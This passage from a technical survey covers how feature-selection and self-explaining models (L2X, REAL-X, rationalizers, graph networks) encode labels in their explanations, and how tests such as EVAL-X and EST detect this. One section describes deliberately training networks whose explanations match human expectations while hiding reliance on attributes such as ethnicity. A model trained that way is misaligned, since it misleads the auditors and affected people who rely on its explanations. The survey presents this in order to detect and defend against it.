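Answering "1" for every test image would also give about 11.4 percent accuracy, because 1 is the most common digit in the test set. The pixel that allowed L2X's own predictor to recognise 96 percent of the digits was therefore practically useless to a predictor that had not trained with L2X.

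BASE-X highlighted few or no pixels for 1s and 7s. The proof allows this saving because a blank mask can stand for a class. BASE-X uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X, so its low score under EVAL-X also supports joint training as the cause.

INVASE is a less clear case of encoding. It highlighted nearly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation with so many inputs. A selection that hardly changes between images can carry little information about the label, so the fall from 93.1 to 50.3 percent may be partly due to the EVAL-X predictor performing poorly on very small selections.

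The exact figure for L2X has the same weakness. A better predictor might extract a little more from its single pixel, but not nearly enough to recognise 96 percent of the digits. The rule for choosing the settings also put L2X at a disadvantage. It favours the smallest selection that keeps accuracy high, and a method that encodes can select very few pixels without losing accuracy. With 50 or 100 pixels, L2X might have relied less on a code and done better under EVAL-X.

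REAL-X lost seven points as well, although its own predictor and the EVAL-X predictor have the same training objective and would agree if both were perfect. A likely explanation is that the REAL-X selector had adapted to errors in its own predictor that the EVAL-X predictor did not share.

### Results on chest X-rays

Anyone can recognise a digit, but a doctor might use explanations of medical images to learn something or to decide whether to trust a model. Jethani and colleagues took 5,600 chest X-rays from a public collection of 112,120, including all 2,776 labelled "cardiomegaly", or enlarged heart. The other 2,824 were labelled "normal". They used 5,000 images for training, 300 for choosing the settings and 300 for testing. The selectors chose blocks of pixels instead of single pixels, and the settings were chosen by the same rule as for the digits.

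| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the EVAL-X predictor |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% |
| REAL-X | 75.0% | 70.3% |

About half of the 5,600 images show an enlarged heart, so a coin flip would be right about 50 percent of the time. With only 300 test images, chance alone can easily move an accuracy by three points. The EVAL-X results for L2X, INVASE and BASE-X are therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, while the result for REAL-X is clearly better. Without the EVAL-X results, all four methods would appear to have found nearly everything that matters, since a model that saw the whole X-ray reached 78.0 percent.

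With only two classes, a selector needs to convey just one bit, which it could do by highlighting one block for an enlarged heart and another for a normal one. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X left out many of the pixels a radiologist would need. REAL-X mostly highlighted areas around the edges of the heart.

Jethani and colleagues then asked two radiologists to judge the explanations of 50 X-rays from the test set. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw the four selections in random order and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. They could declare ties.

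| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 2.85 |
| L2X | 3.57 |

REAL-X came first, or tied for first, almost every time. The experiment is small, and it measures whether the highlighted areas look useful for a diagnosis, not whether the selection encodes. A method that always highlighted the whole chest would probably rank well too. Still, the radiologists did not know any code that a selector and predictor might have developed, so they could judge only what the highlighted areas showed. REAL-X was far ahead in both the radiologists' rankings and the EVAL-X results. The order of the other three methods differed, with L2X last for the radiologists but slightly ahead under EVAL-X, though the EVAL-X differences among those three are too small to mean much.

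### Filling in the hidden inputs

REAL-X requires a predictor that works with almost any combination of visible inputs. Senetaire and colleagues argue that such a predictor is hard to train when every hidden input is set to the same constant. The best predictor may have to change its output abruptly when an input goes from hidden to visible, and neural networks are poor at learning such jumps. Training is even harder when the constant is within the inputs' normal range, as zero is for a digit image.

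Their alternative is to fill in the hidden inputs with plausible values. A separate model learns what complete inputs look like. Given the highlighted values x_v, it draws several possible completions x̃, each of which keeps x_v and fills in the rest. The predictor classifies every completion, and the method averages the results:

p(y | x_v) ≈ the average, over completions x̃, of p(y | x̃).

Suppose the selector highlights one lit pixel from a 3. Many digits could have ink in that position, so the completions would include 3s, 8s, 5s and others, and the averaged prediction would be uncertain. The predictor receives complete images, with nothing that directly marks which pixel came from the original. To get a confident prediction, the selector has to highlight enough of the pen stroke that most completions are 3s.

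The random draws in Hide&Seek, by contrast, do not depend on the visible pixels. In an image, they can produce random speckles that make a real piece of pen stroke easy to spot. Completions that match the visible pixels conceal the mask better, but they require a good model of the data. Senetaire and colleagues also tried simpler methods, such as copying the hidden pixels from another image in the dataset.

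The experiment tested the idea on images that each showed a digit next to a piece of clothing, with the left-right order chosen at random. The label was the digit, so any highlighted pixel in the clothing half counted as an error. About 10 percent of the pixels should be enough to show the digit.

At around that share, filling in the hidden pixels led to fewer errors than setting them to zero, whether the predictor was trained jointly, as in L2X and INVASE, or on random masks, as in REAL-X. Accuracy remained high. Senetaire and colleagues also ran L2X, INVASE and REAL-X with settings closer to the original ones and found that accuracy did not fall as the methods highlighted fewer pixels. They take this as a sign that all three encode the label in the mask.

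Some of the masks showed how this could happen even with a random-mask predictor. When Senetaire and colleagues set hidden pixels to −1, the selector highlighted pixels in the shape of the digit in both the digit half and the clothing half of the image. The predictor could not learn a code from the random masks, but a mask in the shape of a 3 leaves a 3-like pattern in the masked image, and a predictor that can recognise digits may recognise that pattern.

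The choice of constant made a large difference, and the best value varied between datasets. Jethani and colleagues recommend a value outside the normal range but used zero in their own experiments, as Senetaire and colleagues note. In the test with digits and clothing, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the best constant was 3, which supports the recommendation. On an artificial dataset with 11 normally distributed inputs, zero worked best, and constants below −1 or above 1 gave much worse results. Anyone who uses a constant would therefore have to choose it separately for each dataset, usually without knowing the correct explanation.

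Filling in the hidden inputs did not always help. When Senetaire and colleagues trained selectors to explain whether a person in a photograph is smiling, the selectors highlighted the area around the mouth about as often with completions as with constants. This may be because they trained the predictor first and kept it fixed while they trained the selector. In the test with digits and clothing, the two models had trained together, except in the random-mask version. A selector cannot develop a code together with a fixed predictor, so there is less reason to conceal the mask.

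## Text and graph explanations that signal the label through irrelevant parts

Two years before L2X, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a predictor together on text. The selector picks words from a review, and the predictor rates the product from those words alone. L2X explains an existing model, but here the selector and predictor are the model, so every prediction comes with an explanation, which Lei and colleagues call a rationale.

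The training data contain no marks to show which words matter. Training minimises, on average over the reviews,

(prediction error)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words).

This is close to INVASE's objective, with an extra term that favours phrases over scattered words.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on about 1.5 million beer reviews that rated appearance, smell and other aspects. For one review that gave five stars for appearance, a good rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Annotators had marked which sentences described which aspect in 994 reviews. Of the words the method selected for appearance, 96.3 percent came from sentences marked as describing appearance, compared with 80.6 percent for a model based on attention weights. Any word from those sentences counts as correct, even an uninformative one such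 as "a".

This design is attractive because the predictor receives only the words in the rationale. An unselected word can still affect the prediction, though, because the selector reads the whole review and that word can change what it selects. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes the design as guaranteeing that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction.

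### Words that stand for a class

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "degeneration" for a rationale that conveys the label through trivial details such as punctuation or position. In the paper's simplest example, the selector highlights only the first word of a text if the label is 0 and only the last word if the label is 1. The position of that one word is then enough to predict the label perfectly, whatever the word is.

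The two-part test shows that this is encoding. Let the labels be negative (0) and positive (1), and suppose half of the reviews that begin with "The" are positive. Let v be the first position, with "The" as its value.

1. The selector highlights the first word in only half of these reviews, so the value does not settle the selection.
2. The review is always negative when the selector highlights "The" and always positive when it does not, so the selection adds information about the label.

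The word alone gives a log-likelihood of −0.69, while the word and its selection together give 0.

To look for degeneration in a trained model, Yu and colleagues used reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance. They penalised rationales that had more than three pieces or contained more than 20 percent of the words. A model that read the full text reached 82.3 percent accuracy on held-out reviews, and Lei and colleagues' method reached 76.4 percent. Lei and colleagues' method tended to select colour words. For instance, it selected "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing".

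Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so colour words are nearly always available. Yu and colleagues suggest that the selector used some of these words to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. They regard this as a clue to degeneration, but the examples alone cannot confirm encoding. If the selector highlighted "yellow" wherever it occurred, the selection would depend only on that word, and the rationale would not encode even if it was a poor explanation. To encode, the selector would have to highlight "yellow" in some reviews and skip it in others, depending on the rest of the text. A count of those cases would show whether it did, but Yu and colleagues do not give one.

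### A second predictor for the unselected text

A selector that uses a code leaves the informative words outside the rationale. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second predictor, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words. Write L for the first predictor's error, Lᶜ for the complement predictor's error, and h for a fixed margin. The selector's loss gets the extra term

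max(L − Lᶜ + h, 0).

This term is zero only if the unselected words predict the label worse than the rationale does, by at least h. The first-or-last-word code would incur a large penalty because the complement predictor still receives nearly the whole review.

Yu and colleagues also tried a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses this prediction as an extra input when choosing words. They wanted to improve accuracy, but they recognised that this design makes a code easier to learn, since the selector only has to encode the label it has already predicted. The table gives the accuracy of each version on the appearance reviews, this time with equal numbers of positive and negative labels. Accuracy with the full text is 87.1 percent.

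| Selector | Complement predictor in training? | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | No | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Lei and colleagues | Yes | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Predicts the label first | No | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Predicts the label first | Yes | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without the complement predictor, the label-first selector did almost as well as the full text, but it left nearly all the useful words outside the rationale. Adding the complement predictor lowered accuracy by less than two points and moved much of this information into the rationale. The complement predictor made little difference to the original selector, and for both selectors the words left out still predicted the label well above chance.

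Two human evaluators then read reviews with the rationales blanked out, guessed the label and said whether the remaining text was enough to judge by. They found it insufficient in 54.0 percent of cases for the label-first selector with a complement predictor, and in 43.5 percent for the method of Lei and colleagues.

Yu and colleagues prove that a rationale is a best solution to their objective if it meets three conditions: it predicts the label as well as the full text does, the remaining words predict it worse by the margin h, and it is short and has few separate pieces. Some encoding explanations meet all three, such as the one in the earlier three-input example that highlights only the input that the label copies, x1 or x2, and hides x3. The two unselected inputs leave the label's probability at 50 percent, while the explanation predicts the label as well as all three inputs do. The complement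 predictor therefore penalises codes built from irrelevant words, but it can miss marginal encoding.

### A shared encoder

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, trace degeneration to the start of training. An untrained selector may by chance pick a hyphen more often from negative reviews, and joint training can then turn this difference into a code, as it can with two pixels in images of digits. In line with this account, Liu and colleagues found that rationales usually improved when the predictor learned more slowly than the selector, and were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's.

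Their method, Folded Rationalization (FR), makes the two models share most of their parameters. A single encoder turns each word into a list of numbers. One small layer uses these numbers to select words, and another uses the encoding of the selected words to predict the label. The encoder processes the full text during selection, so it cannot adapt only to the words the selector picks.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof. They call a word uninformative if it never changes the probabilities of the label, whichever other words of the text are already known. They argue that, at the best solution, FR gives the same prediction for any two rationales that consist only of uninformative words, so a hyphen could not signal a class. They reason that adding such a word to a text changes neither the prediction nor the selection of the other words, so the encoder must ignore it. The predictor uses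 the same encoder, so it must ignore the word too.

The last step is doubtful because the selection layer can give the same output for different encodings, so an unchanged selection does not show that the encoder ignores the hyphen. The theorem also assumes perfectly trained models and does not cover slightly informative words, which may include colours.

The experiments are better evidence. Liu and colleagues measured how well the selected words overlapped with words people had marked, using the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect match. For beer appearance, FR scored 82.8 and the method with separate encoders scored 72.3. For palate, the scores were 67.0 and 65.5.

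They then planted a code in the selector before joint training. They taught it to highlight or skip the first word of a review depending on the review's label, until this signal matched the label about 75 percent of the time. They paired this selector with an untrained predictor and trained the two together to judge palate. Separate encoders gave higher accuracy than FR (87.6 against 84.8 percent) but much worse rationales, with an F1 of 8.8 against 51.0. The shared encoder greatly weakened the effect of the planted code, though FR's F1 was still well short of its usual 67.0.

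Another option is to train the two models separately, as FRESH does in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020).

### Correlations that the selector creates

In the 2025 paper, several of the same researchers revisit the problem for a dataset with no misleading correlations. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. If the selector highlights them mostly in positive reviews, full stops will be correlated with positive labels in the data that the predictor receives. Liu and colleagues write this as a difference between P(Y | Z), the label's distribution given some piece of text, and P(Y | Z, g), its distribution given that text and that selector g picked it. Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding is based on the same comparison.

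One of the 2025 experiments trained a selector to pick 10 percent of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95 percent accuracy, but one trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent on the same selections. Liu and colleagues take the lower accuracy as evidence that the selections contained little real information about the beer's aroma.

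The gap is probably inflated, because fragments also differ from the full reviews the predictor was trained on. The 95 percent also did not carry over to the validation reviews. Nothing would have led the selector to pick different words for different labels, so the predictor had probably memorised chance patterns in the training set. This is not encoding, which requires a relation that holds in the population, but it shows that a predictor will readily use meaningless patterns.

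### Selectors trained to cause errors

The remedy in the 2025 paper is a second selector, the attacker. Training alternates between two steps.

1. Adjust the attacker so that its selections make the predictor give a wrong label. Leave the predictor alone.
2. Adjust the original selector and the predictor to predict the true label, as usual. Also adjust the predictor to give every label equal probability when it receives the attacker's selections.

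If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can highlight a full stop in a negative one. The second step then moves the predictor's output towards 50 percent when its input is only a full stop, so the original selector no longer gains by picking one. Genuine evidence is harder to attack, because a negative review of a beer's smell seldom praises it.

An attacker can also expose the three-input explanation that passes all of Yu and colleagues' conditions. Suppose x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0. The label copies x2, so it is probably 0. If the attacker highlights x1 alone, a predictor that relies on the code will assign label 1 a 90 percent probability.

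Liu and colleagues show that an attacker that can represent any selection rule can always find a meaningless pattern that the predictor relies on. A trained network may not be able to represent every rule. They report that their method outperformed other recent methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) uses a similar arrangement to obtain a mathematical guarantee. Arthur is the predictor, Merlin selects features to make Arthur give the correct class, and Morgana selects features to make Arthur give the wrong one. Arthur fails on an input if Merlin's selection does not lead to the correct class or Morgana's leads to a wrong one. The theorem states that if Arthur fails on only a small share of inputs, Merlin's selected features completely determine the class on some subset covering almost the whole dataset.

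The first-or-last-word code could not persist under this training, because Morgana could show Arthur the first word of any positive review and Arthur would call the review negative.

The paper uses an example with fish and fruit to show why the guarantee covers only the subset. A version of it has 22 images. In class 1, ten images each show a different fish, and one image shows ten different fruits. In class 2, ten images each show a different one of those fruits, and one image shows all ten fish. Merlin highlights the fish in class 1 and the fruit in class 2, or nothing if the image has none. Arthur predicts class 1 when shown a fish and class 2 when shown a fruit.

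Each fish appears once in class 1 and once in class 2, so an image containing a particular fish has a 50 percent chance of being in class 1. If Merlin selected that fish, the probability rises to 100 percent. Merlin therefore encodes over the full set of 22 images, even though Arthur fails only on the two crowded ones and Morgana cannot change his correct answers on the other 20. Without the two crowded images, each fish identifies class 1 and the encoding disappears.

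The guarantee also depends on how strong Morgana is. If Morgana fails to find misleading selections that exist, Arthur's measured failure rate will be too low and the guarantee will seem stronger than it is.

### Graph networks that explain themselves

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a self-explaining graph network, a selector scores each node or edge and keeps the high-scoring part of the graph, and a predictor classifies this part. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that such networks can reach the best possible loss even when their explanations are unrelated to how they infer the label.

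They construct a dataset of graphs with red and blue nodes, joined at random. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, with no edges to anything else. The following network classifies every graph correctly:

- the selector highlights the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise;
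- the predictor answers "negative" for green and "positive" for violet.

To a user, the network appears to classify graphs by a green or violet node, although every graph contains both. The red and blue nodes that decide the label never appear in an explanation.

To apply the two-part test, suppose that the green and violet nodes are separate inputs and that half the graphs are positive. The green node looks the same in every graph, but the selector highlights it in only half of them, so its value does not determine whether it is highlighted. Every graph where the selector highlights the green node is negative, and the rest are positive. Both parts of the test hold, and the prediction comes entirely from the selection.

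The general theorem applies when every graph contains one node for each class, the graph fully determines the label, and the selector gives each node either the highest score or a fixed low one. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a code built from these class nodes is then an optimal solution for five self-explaining networks: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The objective does not fix which node stands for which class, so a second network could swap green and violet and do equally well. The theorem does not rule out that good explanations are also optimal.

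### Planted codes and a test for them

Azzolin and colleagues first deliberately trained networks to produce such codes. They chose irrelevant nodes for each class and trained the selector to highlight them, while training the whole network to classify correctly. Besides the coloured graphs, they used handwritten digits converted to graphs, molecules, and sentences, each with an isolated comma and full stop added.

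The planted explanations appeared almost exactly as intended, with F1 scores above 92, in eleven of the twelve combinations of three network types and four datasets. Accuracy stayed close to normal. It sometimes improved on the digits, where SMGNN's accuracy rose from 89.9 to 95.3 percent while it highlighted background pixels. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that encoding the label in the explanation can make training easier.

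Someone who controls the training could use this method to hide a network's reliance on a protected attribute such as ethnicity. Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks to produce explanations that closely matched human expectations but omitted the attributes the networks relied on. Overlap with human annotations, which Liu and colleagues used to assess FR, therefore offers little protection against deliberate manipulation.

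Azzolin and colleagues also used the planted codes to check existing tests of explanations, since a good test should reject explanations that use such codes. Many tests change the unselected part of the graph to see whether the prediction changes, but each makes only certain changes. Removing edges from a coloured graph does not alter the numbers of red and blue nodes. Removing everything except a highlighted green node leaves no red or blue nodes, and the network still predicts "negative".

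Their alternative is the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which works as follows.

1. Keep the highlighted part and add back a portion of the rest, to make a partial graph.
2. Run the whole network on the partial graph, including the selector.
3. Repeat this for up to 50 partial graphs, and reject the explanation if the prediction ever changes.

Suppose a graph has six red nodes and five blue ones, and the network highlights green. A partial graph that keeps green, violet, four red nodes and all five blue ones is positive, so the prediction changes and EST rejects the explanation.

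EST rejected at least 94 percent of the planted explanations for digits and molecules, but only 48 to 49 percent for coloured graphs and 49 to 62 percent for sentences. Some other tests rejected almost none of the explanations for coloured graphs. Trying more partial graphs raised EST's rejection rate to about 65 percent in one such case. The remaining misses are expected, because a few dozen random partial graphs may not reverse a large majority of one colour.

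### Codes that nobody planted

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the networks with their ordinary objectives, choosing settings that encouraged small explanations. Some still highlighted irrelevant nodes.

| Data | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the network highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| Coloured graphs | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | Green and violet nodes |
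| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background pixels |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common function words |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

SMGNN produced a code for digits but sensible explanations for sentences, so the type of network alone does not determine the outcome. The pressure to keep explanations small also matters. DIR normally keeps a fixed and fairly large share of the graph. Azzolin and colleagues reduced this share from 50 to 1 percent for the coloured graphs and from 60 to 10 percent for the sentences, yet accuracy fell by only about two points.

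A rejection by EST does not prove encoding. The network may change its prediction only because the partial graphs look unusual, and Azzolin and colleagues accept some false alarms to miss fewer bad explanations. EST would also reject many explanations from a network that always highlighted the green node but used the red and blue ones to predict. In a self-explaining network, however, the predictor sees only the highlighted part, so a network that always showed green could do no better than guess. When the highlighted nodes are the same in every graph and accuracy is still 98 percent, the label must come from the selection.

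## Attributions computed with knowledge of the class

SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients need a class to explain as well as an input. For one X-ray, they can return one set of scores for "enlarged heart" and another for "normal". A researcher who tests them on labelled data can use each example's true label as the class, but then the scores depend on the label that the explanation should help to predict. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues show that a few inputs chosen using these scores can predict the label better than the whole input does, which they call label leakage.

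### How the class changes the ranking

A method that explains class c gives the inputs x the scores e(x, c). Jethani and colleagues call the method class-dependent if e(x, c) changes with c for some inputs. SHAP and LIME are class-dependent because they measure how the model's probability for class c changes when they hide inputs. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are also class-dependent because they use the gradient of that probability. Grad-CAM then sets negative totals to zero.

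With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so an input that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Switching the class therefore flips the sign of each SHAP score, and the top-ranked input for "readmitted" is ranked last for "not readmitted". Since an explanation keeps the top-ranked inputs, it first drops those that count against the chosen class.

The paper gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital's discharge summary includes the words "pt denies chest pain" ("pt" means "patient"). Given the full summary, the chance of readmission is 55 percent. If the patient did return to hospital and the method explains that label, "denies" gets a low score because it makes readmission less likely. Without that word, the note seems to report chest pain, and the chance of readmission may appear to be 80 percent.

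### An illustration with two signals

A small invented example shows the effect on the log-likelihood. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two signals each match it with probability 0.8, independently of each other given the label. When both signals have the same value, the label has that value with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. When they differ, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

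Suppose an explanation may show only one signal. A method that explains the true label shows a signal that matches the label, if any does. A method that explains the predicted class shows a signal that matches the prediction and breaks ties at random. The table gives the probability that an ideal predictor assigns to the true label using only the values shown.

| Case | How often | Both signals shown | One signal, chosen for the true label | One signal, chosen for the predicted class |
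|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals match the label | 64% | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only one matches | 32% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 or 0.2, equally often |
| Neither matches | 4% | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Average log-likelihood** | | −0.374 | −0.279 | −0.500 |

When the method uses the true label, showing one signal scores higher than showing both. The largest gain comes from the 32 percent of cases in which the signals disagree, because the method always hides the wrong one. This gain outweighs the loss in cases where both signals match the label and showing only one lowers the confidence.

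When the attribution is computed with the predicted class, the advantage disappears, and the score is the same as for always showing the first signal. But individual explanations can still mislead someone deciding about a single patient, even though the errors cancel out on average. The user sees one signal and concludes that the prediction is 80 percent certain, while the two signals together make it 94 percent certain when they agree and 50 percent when they disagree.

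### Three results

Jethani and colleagues prove three lemmas about these effects. Here, x_top denotes the values of the n percent of inputs with the highest scores, and ŷ denotes the class the model gives the highest probability.

**Lemma 1.** For some class-dependent method that uses the true label, some distribution of the data and some n,

the average of log q(y | x_top) > the average of log q(y | x).

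In the proof, the input x1 is a random number between 0 and 1, the input x2 is always 0.5, and the label is 1 with probability (x1 + x2) / 2. If x1 = 0.2, this probability is 35 percent. When the label is 1, the method shows only x2, which raises the apparent probability of a 1 to 50 percent. When the label is 0, the method shows only x1, and the probability of a 0 is 65 percent, the same as with both inputs. The selection therefore never lowers the apparent probability of the true label and sometimes raises it. The average log-likelihood is −0.550 with only the selected input and −0.650 with both.

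**Lemma 2.** If a method computes its scores from x alone, then for every distribution and every n,

the average of log q(y | x_top) ≤ the average of log q(y | x).

An explanation computed only from the input can contain no more information about the label than the input does. This limit also applies to methods that explain the predicted class, because the model computes ŷ from x. Puli and colleagues prove the same upper limit for EVAL-X, the score from a predictor trained on random masks.

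**Lemma 3.** For some method that explains the predicted class, some n and some input x that occurs with positive probability,

q(ŷ | x_top) > q(ŷ | x).

For a particular input, an explanation can make the predicted class look more likely than it is, even though Lemma 2 rules out any gain on average. In the proof, x1 is 1 with probability 0.8 and x2 is 1 with probability 0.5. Class 1 is certain if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Otherwise, it has probability 0.5, and classes 2 and 3 have probability 0.25 each. The prediction is therefore always class 1. The method shows x1 if x1 = 1, and x2 otherwise.

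When both inputs are 1, the user sees only x1 = 1, which makes class 1 appear 75 percent likely instead of 50. When both are 0, the user sees only x2 = 0, and the apparent probability is 90 percent instead of 50. This second explanation also encodes, because the method shows x2 only when x1 = 0. Someone who knew the rule could infer that x1 = 0 and correct the estimate to 50 percent. In the first case, knowing the rule does not help, since x1 = 1 already determines the selection.

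Lemma 3 is weak by itself, because any method that hides informative inputs can make a class look too likely for some x. In the two-signal example, this happens even if the explanation always shows the first signal. The specific concern about explaining one class is that the omissions all favor that class. Jethani and colleagues describe a clinician at the start of a shift who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model predicts a 52 percent risk of death, and the highlights support that prediction. The clinician would miss passages that point to a lower risk, which could also affect how to treat the patient.

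### How leakage differs from encoding

The extra information in an encoding explanation comes from inputs that the explanation hides, while in label leakage it comes from the label itself. One can tell the two apart by considering someone who knows the method's rule and already has the full input.

Suppose that the first signal is 1 and the second is 0. Given the full input, each label has a probability of 50 percent. If a method that explains the true label then highlights the first signal, the label must be 1, so someone who knows the full input and the rule learns something from the selection that was not in the input. They could not learn anything new from an encoding explanation, because they could already compute the selection themselves. In symbols, encoding means that q(y | x_v, E_v = 1) differs from q(y | x_v), while q(y | x, E_v = 1) still equals q(y | x). With leakage from the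 true label, this equality can also fail.

Encoding can raise a score that uses only the highlighted values, as in the three-input example, but it cannot raise it above the score of the full input. Leakage can raise it above that level, as in the two-signal example, where the predictor does not need to read the mask.

A predictor that uses the mask can score even higher. If it learns that the highlighted signal usually matches the label, it can assign 96 percent probability to the label that signal indicates, instead of 80 percent, which raises the score from −0.279 to −0.168. A method with access to the label could also encode it in the position of the highlight, by highlighting the first signal for label 1 and the second for label 0. A predictor using the mask would then score a perfect 0, while one using only the values would score −0.500.

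Puli and colleagues left a joint definition of the two problems to future work, and the vocabulary is still unsettled. Ellinson and colleagues (2026) use "information leakage" for codes in the mask that a selector and predictor develop together without access to the true label. Puli and colleagues' comparison for encoding would also flag the two-signal method, since knowing the selection raises the probability from 80 to 96 percent. It would not show whether the extra 16 points came from a hidden input or from the label, so the comparison with the full input is also necessary.

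### Scoring inputs for all classes at once

As an alternative, Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods. These compute one set of scores from x alone and favour inputs that keep the whole set of class probabilities close to what the full input gives. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For class probabilities p(c) from the full input and r(c) from part of it, the divergence is

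KL(p ‖ r) = the sum over classes c of p(c) log(p(c) / r(c)).

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart.

Suppose there are ten signals of the kind described above, six in favour of label 1 and four against, which together give label 1 a probability of 94 percent. An explanation with room for four signals could show four in favour, which would raise the probability to 99.6 percent. A distribution-aware method would instead select three in favour and one against, which would keep the probability at 94 percent.

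SHAP-KL applies the idea to Shapley values. It first trains a predictor p on random masks, then gives every subset s of the inputs the value

v(s) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | m(x, s))),

where m(x, s) is the masked input. An input's score is the average amount by which adding it to a subset raises this value. This amounts to measuring how much the input raises the log probability of a label drawn from the full-input prediction. If the full summary gives a 55 percent chance of readmission, SHAP-KL gives "readmitted" a weight of 0.55 and "not readmitted" a weight of 0.45, whatever happened to the patient.

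SHAP-S, the class-dependent counterpart, uses the same random-mask predictor but explains the probability of one class. In the two-signal example, when the first signal is 1 and the second is 0, SHAP-S gives them scores of 0.3 and −0.3 for label 1, with the signs reversed for label 0. SHAP-KL gives both a score of zero, so its scores give no reason to hide either. When the signals agree, SHAP-KL gives each a score of 0.23.

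Two scores of zero can also mislead users into thinking that neither signal is relevant, when each is strong evidence and the two cancel out. Distribution-aware methods can still permit encoding, as REAL-X does.

Computing SHAP-KL exactly would require evaluating every subset of the inputs, so in practice it uses a sample of subsets. Even with sampling, explaining 2,500 retinal images took about 106 hours. A version called FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output the scores directly. Training took about 49 hours on the same data, and the network then explained all the images in half a minute.

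### Inclusion curves

An explanation that keeps the top 5 percent of inputs may leak while one that keeps half of them does not. Jethani and colleagues therefore use the inclusion curve, which plots the log-likelihood against the share of inputs kept. They compute it at 13 points with a random-mask predictor, and the area under it is

iAUC = the average, over n and examples (x, y), of log p(y | x_top).

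All methods have the same score at 0 percent, where the predictor gets none of the input, and at 100 percent, where it gets all of it. A good ranking raises the curve quickly in between. If the attributions are computed from x alone and the predictor is perfect, then by Lemma 2 no point on the curve can be higher than its end. A curve that rises above its full-input score is therefore a sign of leakage.

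Jethani and colleagues also prove that, among methods without access to the true label, the one with the largest area is distribution-aware. It minimises the KL divergence, averaged over n, between the predictions from the full input and those from the top n percent.

The ranking with the largest area may not give the best explanation at every size, because each explanation must contain all the smaller ones. Suppose x1 and x2 predict the label perfectly together but each predicts it poorly alone, while x3 alone predicts it almost perfectly. The best single input is x3 and the best pair is x1 and x2, but no ranking can put x3 first and also have x1 and x2 as its top two.

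### Tests on medical data

The experiments covered three kinds of medical data:

- **Electrocardiograms.** The task was to detect right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the right side of the heart, which was present in 7.75 percent of 21,430 recordings.
- **Retinal photographs.** The task was to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale, from none to the most severe form. The dataset had 88,702 images.
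- **Discharge summaries.** The task was to predict readmission within 30 days from 5,926 summaries, half of them from patients who were readmitted.

The seven class-dependent methods were SHAP, SHAP-S, FastSHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The three distribution-aware methods were SHAP-KL, FastSHAP-KL and REAL-X. Grad-CAM works only with convolutional networks, so it could not explain the text model. REAL-X failed to train on the text with any of the five settings the researchers tried.

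When the class-dependent methods explained the true label, many of their curves rose above the full-input line on all three datasets. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL generally stayed below it, though FastSHAP-KL rose slightly above it on the retinal images, as did SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries. In a further test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, SHAP-S was above the line and SHAP-KL was below it.

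### Leakage or estimation error

A curve can also cross the line because the predictor is imperfect. It has to learn a different prediction for every subset of the inputs, and it may do this better for small subsets than for the full input. Jethani and colleagues checked that the random-mask predictor separated the classes about as well as the original model when given the full input. On the discharge summaries, it ranked a random readmitted patient above a random other patient 77.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent for the original model. This check is weak evidence of how well the predictor handles small subsets or whether its probabilities are right.

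Jethani and colleagues then used the label-free methods to estimate the size of the error. Since SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL do not have the label, Lemma 2 implies that only the predictor can make them rise above the line. The class-dependent methods rose further, and they conclude that leakage caused most of the excess.

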